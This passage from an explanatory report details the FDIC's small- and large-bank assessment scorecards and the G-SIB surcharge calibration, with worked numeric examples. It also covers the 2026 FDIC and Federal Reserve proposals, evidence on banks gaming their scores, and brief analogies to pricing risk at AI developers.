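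The rate must stay within a fixed range, which the Kansas City Fed gives as 5 to 32 basis points for established community banks. The examiners' overall grade narrows that range to at most 18 basis points for banks graded 1 or 2 and at least 18 for banks graded 4 or 5. In terms of the expected-loss formula, the method estimates probability and uses the assessment base for exposure. It has no separate measure of severity, so two small banks with the same chance of failing pay the same rate even if one's failure would cost the fund much more.

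### Large banks: two scores and a curve

Few large banks fail, so the FDIC couldn't fit the same kind of model to them. Instead, its analysts used expert judgment to rank the large banks by risk as of the end of 2009, placing those that had failed or needed heavy government support as the riskiest. The staff then looked for measures from 2005 to 2008 that would have predicted the ranking, and based the weights largely on the results. *Risk-Based Assessment System for Large Insured Depository Institutions* (Murton, 2010), a memo to the FDIC's board from its director of insurance and research, describes the method. Anyone who scored AI developers would probably have to start from experts' rankings too.

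The FDIC gives each large bank two scores. The performance score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the bank would hold up under stress, and a higher score means more risk. The CAMELS rating counts for 30 percent of this score, the ability to withstand losses on assets for 50 percent, and the ability to withstand a loss of funding for 20 percent. The loss severity score measures how much the fund would lose, relative to the bank's deposits, if the bank failed.

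To put the CAMELS rating on the same scale as the rest, the FDIC converts the weighted rating C into points S:

S = 25 + (20/3)(C² − 1)

A rating of 1 gives 25 points, and a rating of 3.5 or worse gives 100. Because C is squared, the score rises faster as the rating worsens. Going from 1 to 2 adds 20 points, and going from 2 to 3 adds 33.

The FDIC sets two cutoffs for each financial ratio. A bank at or beyond the safe cutoff scores 0, a bank at or beyond the risky one scores 100, and the score rises in a straight line between them. Most cutoffs are the 10th and 90th percentiles among large banks from 2000 to 2009, a period with both good and bad years. Once a bank passes the risky cutoff, more risk on that measure doesn't raise its premium. For example, Murton's hypothetical Bank A has higher-risk assets, such as construction loans and subprime lending, equal to 162 percent of its capital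 and reserves. The cutoff is 135 percent, so it scores 100, as it would at 300 percent. An earlier draft added points for extreme values, but the staff removed those points after banks complained of a cliff effect. The staff preferred to handle extreme cases one bank at a time, through examiners' power to move a total score by up to 15 points.

The FDIC combines the two scores by converting the loss severity score L into a factor and multiplying:

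loss severity factor = 0.8 + (L − 5) × 0.005, with a minimum of 0.8 and a maximum of 1.2

total score = performance score × loss severity factor

The total can't go below 30 or above 90. A bank with a score of 30 pays the lowest rate, now 5 basis points, and a bank with a score of 90 pays the highest, now 32. Between them the rate rises faster and faster, because the FDIC's estimates of failure probability do too. A power curve comes close to the FDIC's own:

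rate = 5 + 27 × (T^3.2 − 30^3.2) ÷ (90^3.2 − 30^3.2)

where T is the total score. Moving from 30 to 50 adds about 3.4 basis points, and moving from 70 to 90 adds about 15.4.

### From inputs to a bill

A hypothetical bank with $110.5 billion of assets and $10.5 billion of tangible equity has an assessment base of $100 billion. The table shows the bank's financial ratios, with the cutoffs and weights from Murton's memo. The FDIC kept the design when it adopted the rule in February 2011 but changed some cutoffs and details, so a real bank with these ratios would get a somewhat different score today.

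| Measure | Bank's value | Safe and risky cutoffs | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asset stress* | | | | |
| Leverage ratio | 9.5% | 13 and 6 | 50 | 10% |
| Concentration (higher-risk assets ÷ capital and reserves) | 54% | 0 and 135 | 40 | 35% |
| Core earnings ÷ assets | 1.1% | 2 and 0 | 45 | 20% |
| Credit quality (loans that examiners have flagged ÷ capital and reserves) | 31% | 8 and 100 | 25 | 35% |
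| *Funding stress* | | | | |
| Core deposits ÷ liabilities | 60% | 79 and 3 | 25 | 60% |
| Balance sheet liquidity ratio | 97.5% | 188 and 7 | 50 | 40% |

Core deposits are deposits that tend to stay at the bank, and the liquidity ratio compares easily sold assets with the cash that might flow out in a crisis. For concentration and credit quality, the FDIC calculates two ratios each and uses whichever gives the higher, riskier score. This bank scores lower on the two unused ratios, which measure fast-growing loan concentrations and underperforming assets.

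The bank's weighted scores are 36.75 for asset stress and 35 for funding stress, and its CAMELS rating of 1.5 converts to a score of 33.3. Its performance score is 0.30 × 33.3 + 0.50 × 36.75 + 0.20 × 35, or 35.4.

For the loss severity score, the FDIC uses standard assumptions, drawn from recent failures, about how fast money would leave the bank and how much its assets would sell for. Suppose the result is a loss of 15 percent of domestic deposits, which scores 51.7 on a scale that reaches 100 at a 29 percent loss. Noncore funding, which includes secured borrowing, is 40 percent of liabilities and scores 25. The memo's weights of 75 and 25 percent produce a loss severity score of 45, which corresponds to a factor of 1.00 and leaves the total score at 35.4. The curve gives a rate of about 5.6 basis points, for an annual bill of about $56 million, or $14 million a quarter.

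If examiners mark the bank one grade worse on all six CAMELS ratings and nothing else changes, its weighted rating rises from 1.5 to 2.5. The CAMELS part of the score goes from 33.3 points to 60, which raises the total score by 8 points to 43.4 and the rate to about 6.9 basis points. The bank pays $13 million a year more, a 23 percent increase. That is small for a bank rated worse in every category, because its strong financial ratios keep it on the flat part of the curve.

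The same downgrade costs a weaker bank more. If the asset-stress score were 80 and the funding-stress score 60, the downgrade would still add 8 points, but each point would raise the premium by more.

| Bank with a $100 billion base | CAMELS 1.5 | CAMELS 2.5 | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong financial ratios | 5.6 bp ($56 million) | 6.9 bp ($69 million) | $13 million |
| Weak financial ratios | 12.6 bp ($126 million) | 16.6 bp ($166 million) | $40 million |

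Loss severity affects a bank's rate less than it would under strict expected-loss pricing. Suppose two banks each have a performance score of 60. One bank's failure would cost the FDIC about 1.5 percent of that bank's domestic deposits and the other's about 25 percent, and their noncore funding scores are just as far apart. The first gets a severity factor of 0.8 and pays about 7.9 basis points, while the second gets 1.2 and pays about 17.8. The loss is roughly 17 times as large, but the rate is only 2.3 times as high. The factor's narrow range protects banks from an estimate that may be badly wrong, but it also means that banks whose failure would be unusually expensive pay too little.

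The curve gives only an initial rate. According to the FDIC's *Proposed Assessment Rate Adjustment Guidelines for Large and Highly Complex Institutions* (2011), examiners make any changes to a bank's score before it is converted to a rate, and other adjustments follow. A bank with a lot of long-term unsecured debt gets a lower rate, because the holders of that debt absorb losses before the fund does. A bank that holds other banks' unsecured debt can pay more, since one failure could then lead to another. Some banks that rely heavily on brokered deposits can also pay more.

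### Banks with trading floors and powerful parents

The FDIC uses a separate scorecard for what it calls highly complex institutions. These include banks with at least $50 billion of assets whose parent company has at least $500 billion. They also include processing banks, which earn most of their revenue from services such as holding other people's securities. The FDIC's *Assessment Rate Adjustment Guidelines for Large and Highly Complex Institutions* (2011) set the threshold for processing banks at $500 billion of assets held for clients.

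Both scorecards use the same 30, 50 and 20 percent split and the same calculation of loss severity. The differences reflect how big trading banks got into trouble in 2008. The concentration measure replaces fast-growing loan portfolios with the amounts owed to the bank by its 20 largest counterparties (the parties on the other side of its loans and derivative contracts) and by the single largest one. The funding part adds a third ratio, short-term funding as a share of assets, with a weight of 20 percent.

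These banks also get a market risk score, which shares the 35 percent weight for credit quality according to how much of the bank's business is trading. If trading assets make up 20 percent of its loans, securities and trading assets combined, market risk counts for a fifth of that weight, or 7 percent, and credit quality counts for the other 28 percent. Volatility of trading revenue makes up 60 percent of the market risk score. The capital the bank must hold against trading losses makes up 20 percent, and assets so rarely traded that the bank has to estimate their value itself make up the remaining 20 percent.

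Murton's staff had also wanted to use the extra interest that investors demand on a bank's bonds. They dropped it from the scorecard because prices in thinly traded markets can move for reasons unrelated to the bank, and left it for examiners to consider case by case.

### Charging for risk when the bank takes it

The 2011 scorecards replaced a system that the FDIC had revised two years earlier. The old system sorted banks into four risk categories by their examiners' ratings and capital. Within the best category, it based a large bank's rate on its CAMELS ratings, some financial ratios and any credit agency ratings of its long-term debt.

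Dodd-Frank forced the FDIC to stop using debt ratings by requiring all federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. The FDIC also had evidence that it would lose little by dropping them, since many large banks had no rating history, and among those that did, adding debt ratings to the other measures did not improve predictions.

The FDIC also wanted the redesign to make banks pay more when they took risks. Bad loans, falling earnings and examiners' downgrades mostly appear after a bank has made its mistakes. Premiums based on them stay low while risk is building and rise once the bank is in trouble, when a higher bill can no longer change the decisions that caused the trouble and may make things worse. The FDIC therefore looked for measures that would show, in good years, which banks would fare worse in bad ones.

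Suppose the strong bank in the example makes construction loans during a boom until its higher-risk assets rise from 54 to 135 percent of capital and reserves. Its credit quality score stays the same because every borrower is still paying. But its concentration score rises from 40 to 100, which adds 10.5 points to its total score and raises its rate from 5.6 to about 7.4 basis points. The bank pays about $18 million more a year before any loan has gone bad, a larger increase than it would face if every CAMELS rating worsened by a full grade. It is less clear whether $18 million would deter a bank earning over $1 billion a year.

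Some banks objected that the staff had chosen the measures by looking back at 2005 to 2009, years of extraordinary stress. The FDIC replied that stress reveals risks that stay hidden in prosperity, which is a good reason to use a crisis as the test. But a model fitted to a single crisis may mostly work for crises of the same kind, and this one began in lending. For the period covered, at least, the measures' 2006 values would have matched the later ranking more than twice as well as the financial ratios then in use did.

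### The June 2026 proposal

On 25 June 2026 the FDIC's board voted unanimously to propose the largest change to large-bank pricing since 2011. The FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Assessments Thresholds, Rate Schedules, and Adjustments* (2026) lists three main changes. The line between small and large banks would move from $10 billion to $30 billion in assets, adjusted for inflation every four years. Initial rates would fall by 2 basis points for small banks and 1 for all others, as long as the fund's reserve ratio stays below 2 percent. Large and highly complex banks could earn a further discount of up to 1 basis point by preparing for their own failure.

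The FDIC estimates that 76 banks would be reclassified as small under the new threshold and would together pay about $129 million a year less, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. Some of them might pay more, because the two methods assess the same bank differently, so the FDIC would let each keep the large-bank method for eight quarters. The 2-point cut for small banks would undo the increase that took effect in January 2023, when the fund was below its minimum. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC proposes to adjust assessment methodologies, rate schedules* (2026) puts the total saving for the industry at $4 billion a year, about a third of what banks now pay.

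The proposal still appears to be pending in early December 2026. The comment period closed on 31 August. The board's 17 November vote covered custodial deposits and the reserve ratio target for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *FDIC Board Approves Custodial Deposit Rulemaking and 2027 Ratio Notice* (2026), but not assessment rates.

The FDIC calls the discount a resolution readiness adjustment. Resolution is the process of selling or winding up a failed bank. The discount has two halves, each worth 0.5 basis points. To earn the first, a bank has to fill a virtual data room, a secure online archive where possible buyers can inspect its records, within 48 hours. The FDIC would give at least four weeks' notice and repeat the test every three years. A bank that left out any required item would get none of this half, and no bank would receive it until every bank that had signed up at the start had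 taken the test, which could take a year. To earn the second half, a bank agrees to give the FDIC temporary access to its data systems, including deposit and loan records. It would get this reduction at once, but would have to repay it if it failed to provide the access.

The rest of the price depends on an estimate of the bank's risk, but a bank earns this discount by doing something the FDIC can check. The FDIC only has to see whether the documents are in the data room after 48 hours. A supervisor of AI developers could use the same approach without knowing the chance of a catastrophe. For instance, it could lower the fee of any developer that shut down every running copy of a model in a timed drill.

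The FDIC justifies the size of the discount by arguing that a prepared bank would cost the fund less if it failed. For the bank in the example, 1 basis point is worth $10 million a year. If its chance of failing in a given year is 1 in 1,000, the fund breaks even only if preparation would save it $10 billion at the failure, a tenth of everything the bank owes. At 1 in 100, the break-even saving is $1 billion. Readiness is worth more to the fund in a riskier bank than in a safer one, yet both would get the same 1 basis point. That would cut the bill by about 18 percent for a bank that pays 5.6 basis points but only about 3 percent for one that pays 30, so the discount is a weaker incentive for the banks most likely to need the data room.

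Jonathan Gould, who runs the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, and sits on the FDIC's board, called the adjustment "creative" in his statement on the vote (OCC 2026). He added that banks should be able to understand clearly what work it requires and what standards the FDIC will apply. Sullivan & Cromwell note that the proposal doesn't discuss the cybersecurity and privacy risks of collecting so much bank data in one place, or of opening a bank's systems to the FDIC's contractors. A bank could lower its premium through the discount while taking on a risk the scorecard doesn't measure.

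## How does the surcharge on the largest banks turn systemic importance into capital?

The FDIC bases its premiums on losses to its own insurance fund and hardly counts the losses a bank's failure causes to other banks, to markets and to people who lose their jobs in a resulting recession. The G-SIB surcharge addresses those wider losses. Regulators score how much damage a bank's failure would do to the financial system and convert the score into a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets. A bank without that much extra capital faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

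The largest US banks calculate two scores of their systemic importance every year. One follows the standard of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of central banks and supervisors, and the other is the Federal Reserve's own. Each score leads to a capital surcharge, and the bank must meet the higher one. Eight US banks are currently subject to a surcharge.

### The Basel score

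The Basel score has five categories, each worth 20 percent:

- Size is the total of the bank's exposures, including promises to lend that it has not yet had to keep.
- Interconnectedness covers what the bank owes other financial firms, what they owe it, and the value of the securities it has issued.
- Substitutability covers payments, safekeeping of clients' securities, and underwriting, which are services that other firms would struggle to take over quickly.
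- Complexity covers derivatives, securities held for trading or sale, and hard-to-value assets.
- Cross-jurisdictional activity covers claims on foreigners and debts to them.

These categories contain twelve indicators between them. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to amend the US system, sets out the current calculation. For each indicator, the bank divides its own amount by a world total:

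indicator score = weight × (bank's amount ÷ world total) × 10,000

The world total is the sum of the amounts at the 75 largest banks and any others the Basel Committee includes that year. A bank with 1 percent of the world total in every indicator would score 100.

The table shows the scores of a hypothetical bank with $1.5 trillion of risk-weighted assets. Where a category has several indicators, the share shown is the average of the bank's shares of them. For instance, the bank's complexity share is 6 percent because it has 8 percent of the world's derivatives and 5 percent of each of the other two complexity indicators.

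| Category | Bank's share of world total | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 4% | 80 |
| Interconnectedness | 5% | 100 |
| Substitutability | 9% | 100 (180 before the cap) |
| Complexity | 6% | 120 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 3% | 60 |
| Total | | 460 |

A score of 130 or more makes a bank a G-SIB. Scores from 130 to 229 carry a surcharge of 1 percent, and each further band of 100 points adds half a percentage point, up to 2.5 percent for scores from 430 to 529. At 530 the surcharge rises to 3.5 percent, and every 100 points after that adds one percentage point. With 460 points, this bank has a surcharge of 2.5 percent, or $37.5 billion of capital.

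Without the cap on substitutability, the bank's score would rise to 540 and its Basel surcharge to $52.5 billion. Once a bank's average share of payments, custody and underwriting passes 5 percent, further growth in those businesses adds nothing to its score. The FDIC similarly stops charging for extra risk once a ratio passes its risky cutoff. The Federal Reserve estimates that the cap would bind for five of the eight US G-SIBs under its proposed changes. The score would then no longer distinguish among those five by how much the payment system depends on each.

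### The US score

The Federal Reserve adopted its own score in 2015. It keeps four of the Basel categories but replaces substitutability with short-term wholesale funding, money that a bank borrows for short periods, mostly from professional lenders. When these lenders get nervous, they quickly stop lending, and the bank has to sell assets in a hurry. Those sales lower the price of the same assets at other banks, which may then have to sell too.

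For the other four categories, the Federal Reserve multiplies a bank's dollar amounts by fixed coefficients and does not divide them by this year's world total. Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, a note from the trade group for the largest US banks, write out where the coefficients come from:

coefficient = weight ÷ (average world total for 2012 and 2013, in dollars) × 10,000 × 2

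The world totals in this formula never change, and the 2 at the end doubles every score. Funding has its own formula:

funding score = 350 × weighted short-term wholesale funding ÷ risk-weighted assets

The weights in the funding measure depend on the source of the money and how soon the bank must repay it.

If the hypothetical bank's amounts are the same percentages of the 2012–13 totals, its four shared categories score twice as much as before, or 720 points. If its weighted short-term funding is $600 billion, or 40 percent of its risk-weighted assets, that adds 140 points. US surcharges rise by half a percentage point for every 100 points of score throughout the scale, so 860 points mean a surcharge of 4.5 percent, or $67.5 billion. The bank has to meet this surcharge because it exceeds the $37.5 billion from the Basel score. The Federal Reserve finds that its own score produces surcharges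 about twice as high, on average, as those from the Basel score.

The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2015), which introduced the surcharge, fixed the totals used in the coefficients so that banks could predict their scores and plan ahead. A bank that sells $100 billion of derivatives knows exactly how many points it will lose, whatever other banks do that year. A lower surcharge takes effect at the start of the year after the bank calculates it, but a higher one takes a year longer, so a bank that shrinks in the meantime can avoid some or all of the increase.

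### Equal expected harm

A score ranks banks but doesn't say how much capital each should hold. In 2015 the Federal Reserve published its reasoning on that question in a staff paper, and the derivation needs only a few lines of algebra. The Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* starts from expected impact, which is the probability that a bank fails multiplied by the harm its failure would do to others. The aim is to bring each G-SIB's expected impact down to that of an ordinary large bank, called the reference bank. If a G-SIB's failure would do twice as much harm, it must be half as likely to fail:

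H<sub>G</sub> × p(k + s) = H<sub>R</sub> × p(k)

Here H<sub>G</sub> and H<sub>R</sub> are the harm from the failure of the G-SIB and of the reference bank, respectively, k is the capital that every large bank must hold, s is the surcharge, and p is the annual probability of failure at a given level of capital. Capital is measured as a percentage of risk-weighted assets.

To estimate p, the staff collected the yearly profits and losses of the 50 largest US bank holding companies from 1987 to 2014, as percentages of risk-weighted assets. They looked at the worst 5 percent of results and found that a simple curve fitted them well:

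return = 2.18 × ln(x) − 4.36

where x is the percentage of results that were at least that bad. In the worst 1 percent of cases, a bank lost at least 4.4 percent of its risk-weighted assets. In the worst 0.1 percent it lost at least 9.4 percent. Every tenfold increase in rarity adds about 5 points to the loss.

The staff assumed that a bank fails when losses bring its capital down to some failure point f. The chance of failure is then the chance of losing k − f or more in a year, which the curve gives, in percent, as:

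p(k) = e^((f + 4.36 − k) ÷ 2.18)

Probability falls exponentially as capital rises, and each additional 1.5 points of capital cuts it in half. Dividing p(k + s) by p(k) cancels both f and k and leaves e^(−s ÷ 2.18). By the equal-harm condition, that ratio must equal H<sub>R</sub> ÷ H<sub>G</sub>. Taking logarithms gives the surcharge:

s = 2.18 × ln(H<sub>G</sub> ÷ H<sub>R</sub>)

A bank whose failure would do twice the reference bank's harm needs 1.5 percent of extra capital. The requirement rises to 3 percent at four times the harm and 4.5 percent at eight times. The regulator needs to know only the ratio of harms, not the capital level at which banks fail, how much capital they already hold, or what a failure would cost in dollars. This makes the method convenient for pricing disasters too rare to measure.

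JPMorgan Chase had the highest US score in 2015, an estimated 857, and the Federal Reserve gave the reference bank a score of 100. The harm ratio is therefore 8.57, which gives a surcharge of 2.18 × ln(8.57), or about 4.7 percent. If the reference bank had a 1-in-100 chance of failing each year, JPMorgan's chance would have to fall to 1 in 857 for the two banks to have the same expected harm. With the scores as the measure of harm, that is 1 a year for each bank.

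### The choices behind the formula

The Federal Reserve acknowledged in the same paper that no calibration method is widely accepted. It considered instead using the surcharge to offset the cheap borrowing that the largest banks enjoy when lenders expect a government rescue. It reasoned that extra capital could do this by making a rescue less likely and by raising the bank's cost of funding. It found the expected impact framework more useful, but that framework also depends on several judgments.

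The largest is the choice of reference bank. The staff listed four candidates, and the table applies the formula to JPMorgan with each.

| Reference bank | Its Basel score | JPMorgan's surcharge | Its US score | JPMorgan's surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with $50 billion of assets | 3 | 11.0% | 37 | 6.9% |
| Bank with $250 billion of assets | 23 | 6.6% | 60 | 5.8% |
| Highest-scoring bank that is not a G-SIB | 51 | 4.9% | 85 | 5.0% |
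| Hypothetical bank on the cut-off line | 130 | 2.8% | 100 | 4.7% |

Besides choosing the bank on the cut-off line, the Federal Reserve had to decide where to draw the line. On the US score, the highest-scoring bank outside the G-SIBs had 85 and the lowest-scoring G-SIB had 213. A line anywhere in that gap would have picked out the same eight banks, but JPMorgan's surcharge would have ranged from 5.0 percent with the line at the bottom to 3.0 percent at the top. Officials put the line near the bottom, citing their legal duty to protect US financial stability and the danger that short-term funding spreads panic. On the Basel score, they put it near the top of the gap, at 130, to match other countries. These decisions account for most of the difference between JPMorgan's two surcharges.

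The formula also assumes that harm rises in proportion to the score, so a bank with twice the score does twice the damage. The staff thought harm probably rises faster, because selling a larger portfolio in a hurry depresses prices more. If doubling the score multiplied the harm by 2.3, JPMorgan's surcharge would be 5.6 percent.

The slope of 2.18 is estimated from data that include few losses large enough to bring down a G-SIB, and banks that failed left the sample before their final losses were recorded. Government rescues in 2008 also kept losses smaller than they would have been, while later reforms should make large losses rarer. The staff assumed that these two effects roughly cancelled out. Statistical uncertainty alone puts JPMorgan's surcharge between 4.1 and 5.3 percent.

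On the Federal Reserve's logarithmic curve, each half-point increase in the surcharge requires a 26 percent higher score, so the bands would widen from about 50 points for a bank at 200 to about 200 points for a bank at 800. The Federal Reserve instead made every band 100 points wide. Officials didn't want the smaller G-SIBs to cross narrow bands too often, and they didn't trust the curve enough to let the biggest banks grow a long way without adding capital. With these bands, seven of the eight banks had surcharges below the ranges the staff calculated for the US score. JPMorgan's, at 4.5 percent, fell inside its range.

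Others have used different inputs in the same framework. Jiron, Passmore and Werman, in *An empirical foundation for calibrating the G-SIB surcharge*, estimate a new failure curve, choose a reference bank for each indicator by a statistical grouping method, and recalibrate the link between scores and harm. The Financial Services Forum (2025), the trade group behind Campbell's note, argues for lower surcharges because G-SIBs must now also issue long-term debt that can absorb losses if they fail. It assumes this debt makes failure 30 percent less likely and 10 percent less harmful. Expected impact then falls to 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent, of its former level, a reduction equivalent to about one percentage point of capital on the Federal Reserve's curve. The algebra is sound, so the dispute is over the 30 and 10 percent assumptions.

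### A scale that moves and a scale that drifts

A bank's Basel score can change even when the bank doesn't, because the score measures the bank's shares of world totals. If foreign rivals shrink and the world totals fall by 20 percent while the hypothetical bank stays the same, its shares rise by a quarter, its Basel score goes from 460 to 550, and its Basel surcharge goes from 2.5 to 3.5 percent. If it had only the Basel surcharge to meet, it would need another $15 billion in capital. As a US bank it would need nothing more, because the US score doesn't depend on current world totals and already results in a requirement of $67.5 billion. Exchange rates can also change the Basel score. The Basel Committee publishes the totals in euros, and the Federal Reserve converts them into dollars at the year-end rate, so a weaker euro makes foreign banks look smaller and US banks' shares look larger.

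A score based on shares can also miss a danger that grows at every bank at once. If every large bank doubled its derivatives, no score would change. A share-based score for frontier AI developers would have the same problem, because their computing power tends to grow together.

The US score avoids these problems but drifts upward with the economy. Campbell and colleagues calculate that the US size score of a bank with a constant share of the world total would have risen by 29 percent, while its Basel size score would have stayed the same. If the hypothetical bank's scores in all four shared categories rose that much, its total US score would go from 860 to 1,069 and its surcharge from 4.5 to 5.5 percent. The fixed bands raise the surcharge more than the logarithmic curve would, since the same increase in score would add only about half a percentage point on the curve.

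The drift also conflicts with the derivation. The surcharge should depend on how much worse a G-SIB's failure would be than an ordinary large bank's. Economic growth raises the scores of both, so their ratio should stay about the same. But the reference score stays at 100, so the formula treats ordinary growth as an increase in systemic risk.

The Federal Reserve reports that the US and Basel scores moved largely in parallel from 2016 to 2019. They diverged more after the pandemic began, when emergency government policies coincided with a rapid expansion of bank balance sheets. From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the eight G-SIBs' total US score rose by 18 percent while their total Basel score fell by 3 percent.

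### The March 2026 proposal

On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed dividing the coefficients for the four shared categories by 1.2 to remove the roughly 20-point gap that had opened between the two scores since 2019. It would then lower the coefficients each year in line with growth in nominal US GDP, averaged over three years. A bank's score would stay the same if the bank grew as fast as the economy and fall if it grew more slowly. If average GDP shrank, the Federal Reserve would leave the coefficients unchanged so that banks wouldn't need more capital during a slump.

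Banks would also report yearly averages for nine indicators that they now measure only on 31 December. The averages would use daily figures for positions that a bank can easily trade, such as derivatives, and monthly figures for the rest. The Federal Reserve estimates that this change alone would raise US scores by about 2 percent, mostly through derivatives, which G-SIBs tend to cut back at the end of the year.

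The US bands would shrink from 100 points to 20, and each step would fall from half a percentage point to a tenth. At present, if the hypothetical bank's score rises from 829 to 830, it needs another $7.5 billion of capital. Under the proposal, a one-point rise could add at most $1.5 billion. The Basel bands would stay as they are, for consistency with other countries.

The proposal would also add foreign derivatives to the cross-jurisdictional category for the first time, and private equity funds and exchange-traded funds would count as financial firms in the measure of a bank's links with the rest of the system. These additions would raise scores slightly.

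The proposal would cut the average surcharge by 0.4 percentage points and total required capital under the surcharge by $23 billion, or 10 percent. The US score now sets the surcharge for all eight banks, but under the proposal the Basel surcharge would be higher for two of them. The Federal Reserve lists lower funding costs and more lending among the likely benefits, but says the banks could become less able to withstand losses, which would make financial crises more likely and more severe.

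### The fight over funding

Some of the biggest banks disagree about how the surcharge should count short-term wholesale funding. Today's formula divides a bank's funding by its risk-weighted assets, and the proposal would use the dollar amount alone. If two banks each had $300 billion of weighted short-term funding, but one had $600 billion of risk-weighted assets and the other had $1.8 trillion, the first would get 175 points for its funding today and the second would get 58. Under the proposal, both would get the same number of points.

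*Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reported in June that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America had raised concerns about the change, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley backed it. These positions are consistent with the Federal Reserve's expectation that funding scores will fall substantially at banks with relatively few risk-weighted assets and rise at banks with many.

The Federal Reserve argues that the damage from a fire sale depends on how much a bank has to sell. It also points out that a bank can, oddly, lower its score under the current formula by adding risk-weighted assets while its funding stays the same. The ratio of funding to risk-weighted assets measures how much a bank depends on lenders who might leave, but that dependence is mainly a sign that the bank may fail. In the expected-impact formula, the score represents the harm a failure would cause, so the dollar amount of funding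 seems the better fit.

The proposal would also reset funding's share of the US score to 20 percent for the eight banks together. Officials in 2015 intended that share, but they had little data, and funding has made up about 30 percent. The reset accounts for about half of the fall in US scores and is unrelated to economic growth. The banks that rely most on short-term lenders would gain from it.

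### How much growth to take out

Campbell and colleagues accept the proposal's direction but think it should go much further. US economic activity, measured in current dollars, has grown by 91 percent since the end of 2012, and they would lower the coefficients to match. By their figures, the average surcharge is now 2.7 percent and would be 2.3 percent under the proposal, 1.7 percent after a full adjustment for growth, and 1.4 percent under the Basel score alone.

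The Federal Reserve tested three other ways to correct for past growth, all combined with its other changes.

| Adjustment to the coefficients | Change in average surcharge | Change in total surcharge capital |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by 1.2 (the proposal) | −0.4 points | −10% |
| Consumer prices since 2015, up 34% | −0.6 points | −18% |
| Latest world totals in place of 2012–13 totals | −0.3 points | −2.4% |
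| Cut by 40%, from the growth in reference banks' scores | −0.7 points | −22% |

Almost everyone involved agrees that the coefficients should move, but what they should follow is a harder question. The options give very different results because the world's large banks have grown much more slowly than the US economy, with world totals rising by less than 20 percent on average. A G-SIB that kept pace with other large banks would have grown in size by only 29 percent, so a 91 percent adjustment would make it look much less dangerous. That may be right if the concern is how well the American economy could absorb a failure, but it is harder to defend if the concern is the bank's place in the global financial system, where the G-SIBs' shares have hardly changed.

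The expected-impact formula supports the option in the last row of the table, because in that formula a G-SIB's harm matters only relative to the reference bank's. From 2015 to 2024, the US scores of three ordinary large banks outgrew their Basel scores by about 40 percent. The Federal Reserve rejected the option because it relies on rough estimates of those banks' short-term funding.

There are also reasons to remove less growth than Campbell and colleagues want. The coefficients use world totals from 2012 and 2013, but the staff set the reference score of 100 using banks' figures from the end of 2014, so some of the 91 percent growth was already in the scores at calibration. The staff also believed in 2015 that their method probably understated the right surcharge for the biggest banks. The drift may have accidentally corrected some of that understatement, though a deliberate correction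 would be easier to justify.

Tying the coefficients to consumer prices would lower surcharges more than the proposal does at first, but less in the long run, because US GDP in current dollars has outgrown consumer prices by about 3 percentage points a year since 1950. A G-SIB that grew with the economy would therefore slowly need more capital.

The comment period closed on 18 June, but the rule was still not final in early December. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected to finish it shortly but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The old coefficients still apply. On 2 December, Walker (2026) reported in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that the gap between the US and Basel surcharges was the largest ever.

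## Do the firms being scored game the score?

A bank can lower its score by doing less of what the score measures, by cutting back only for a few days around the reporting date, or by reporting a lower estimate of its own risk without changing anything else. Regulators should mostly welcome a bank that really shrinks its riskiest business, but they are worse off if a bank holds less capital against the same risk. The evidence that banks make cosmetic changes is much stronger than the thin evidence that they really cut back.

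### Holding back near a step

Because surcharges rise in steps, a bank at 825 on the US score has a strong reason to stay below 830, where the next step begins, while a bank at 780 has room to grow. If banks respond to the surcharge, those just under a step should expand the measured activities more slowly than other banks.

Federal Reserve economists Migueis and Peirce (2025) tested this in *Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk*, using yearly figures for 40 large banks around the world from 2013 to 2021, 276 observations in all. They counted a bank as near a surcharge increase if its score was within about 5 percent of the next step, so for the step at 230 it needed a score of 220 or more. Only 36 observations qualified. For each of the twelve indicators in the Basel score, they compared the next year's growth at these banks with growth at the rest.

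Banks' holdings of securities for trading or sale grew 18.7 percentage points more slowly near a step, compared with the same banks in other years. Adding comparisons between banks cut that estimate to about 5 points, which could easily have been chance. In this broader comparison, claims on other financial firms and underwriting each grew 7.7 points more slowly. The other nine indicators showed no clear slowdown. The overall score grew about 1 point more slowly, well within the range of chance.

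Even the three positive results need some caution. The study has 24 estimates of this kind, two for each indicator, and chance alone would produce two or three that pass its loosest test (the 10 percent level). The slowdown in claims on financial firms is the hardest to dismiss as chance, because it passes at the 1 percent level. The scores of the eight US G-SIBs grew 5 or 6 points more slowly near a step, which would matter if the effect were real, but 40 observations are too few to tell.

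Migueis and Peirce also found that total exposures grew 3.5 to 3.9 percentage points a year faster at banks just past a step than at other banks. They suggest that a bank may cross a step as part of a plan for sustained growth. That would make sense, because a bank that has just reached a score of 830 can add another 99 points before its surcharge rises again. The steps may therefore affect the timing of a bank's growth more than the amount.

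Slower growth in risky activity wouldn't count as gaming. The surcharge makes a bank bear some of the cost of the harm its failure might do, and regulators hope it will respond by dropping some planned expansion. The activity is then smaller all year, which reduces the likely damage if the bank fails. Favara, Ivanov and Rezende (2021), whom Migueis and Peirce cite, found that G-SIBs lent less to companies after the surcharge arrived, but total lending didn't fall because borrowers switched to other banks. That is probably a good outcome if the other banks are smaller and their failure would do less harm. Profitable banks may accept the surcharge and keep growing, though. Goel, Lewrick and Mathur (2022) found that less profitable banks shrank in response to higher surcharges while profitable ones kept growing in systemic importance.

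The Federal Reserve has observed that US scores tend to cluster just under the steps, especially at year-end. Lasting restraint could explain the clustering, but not why it is stronger at year-end. For most indicators, Migueis and Peirce measure growth from one year-end to the next, so they can't distinguish a bank that held back all year from one that held back only in the last week of December.

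### Shrinking for the reporting date

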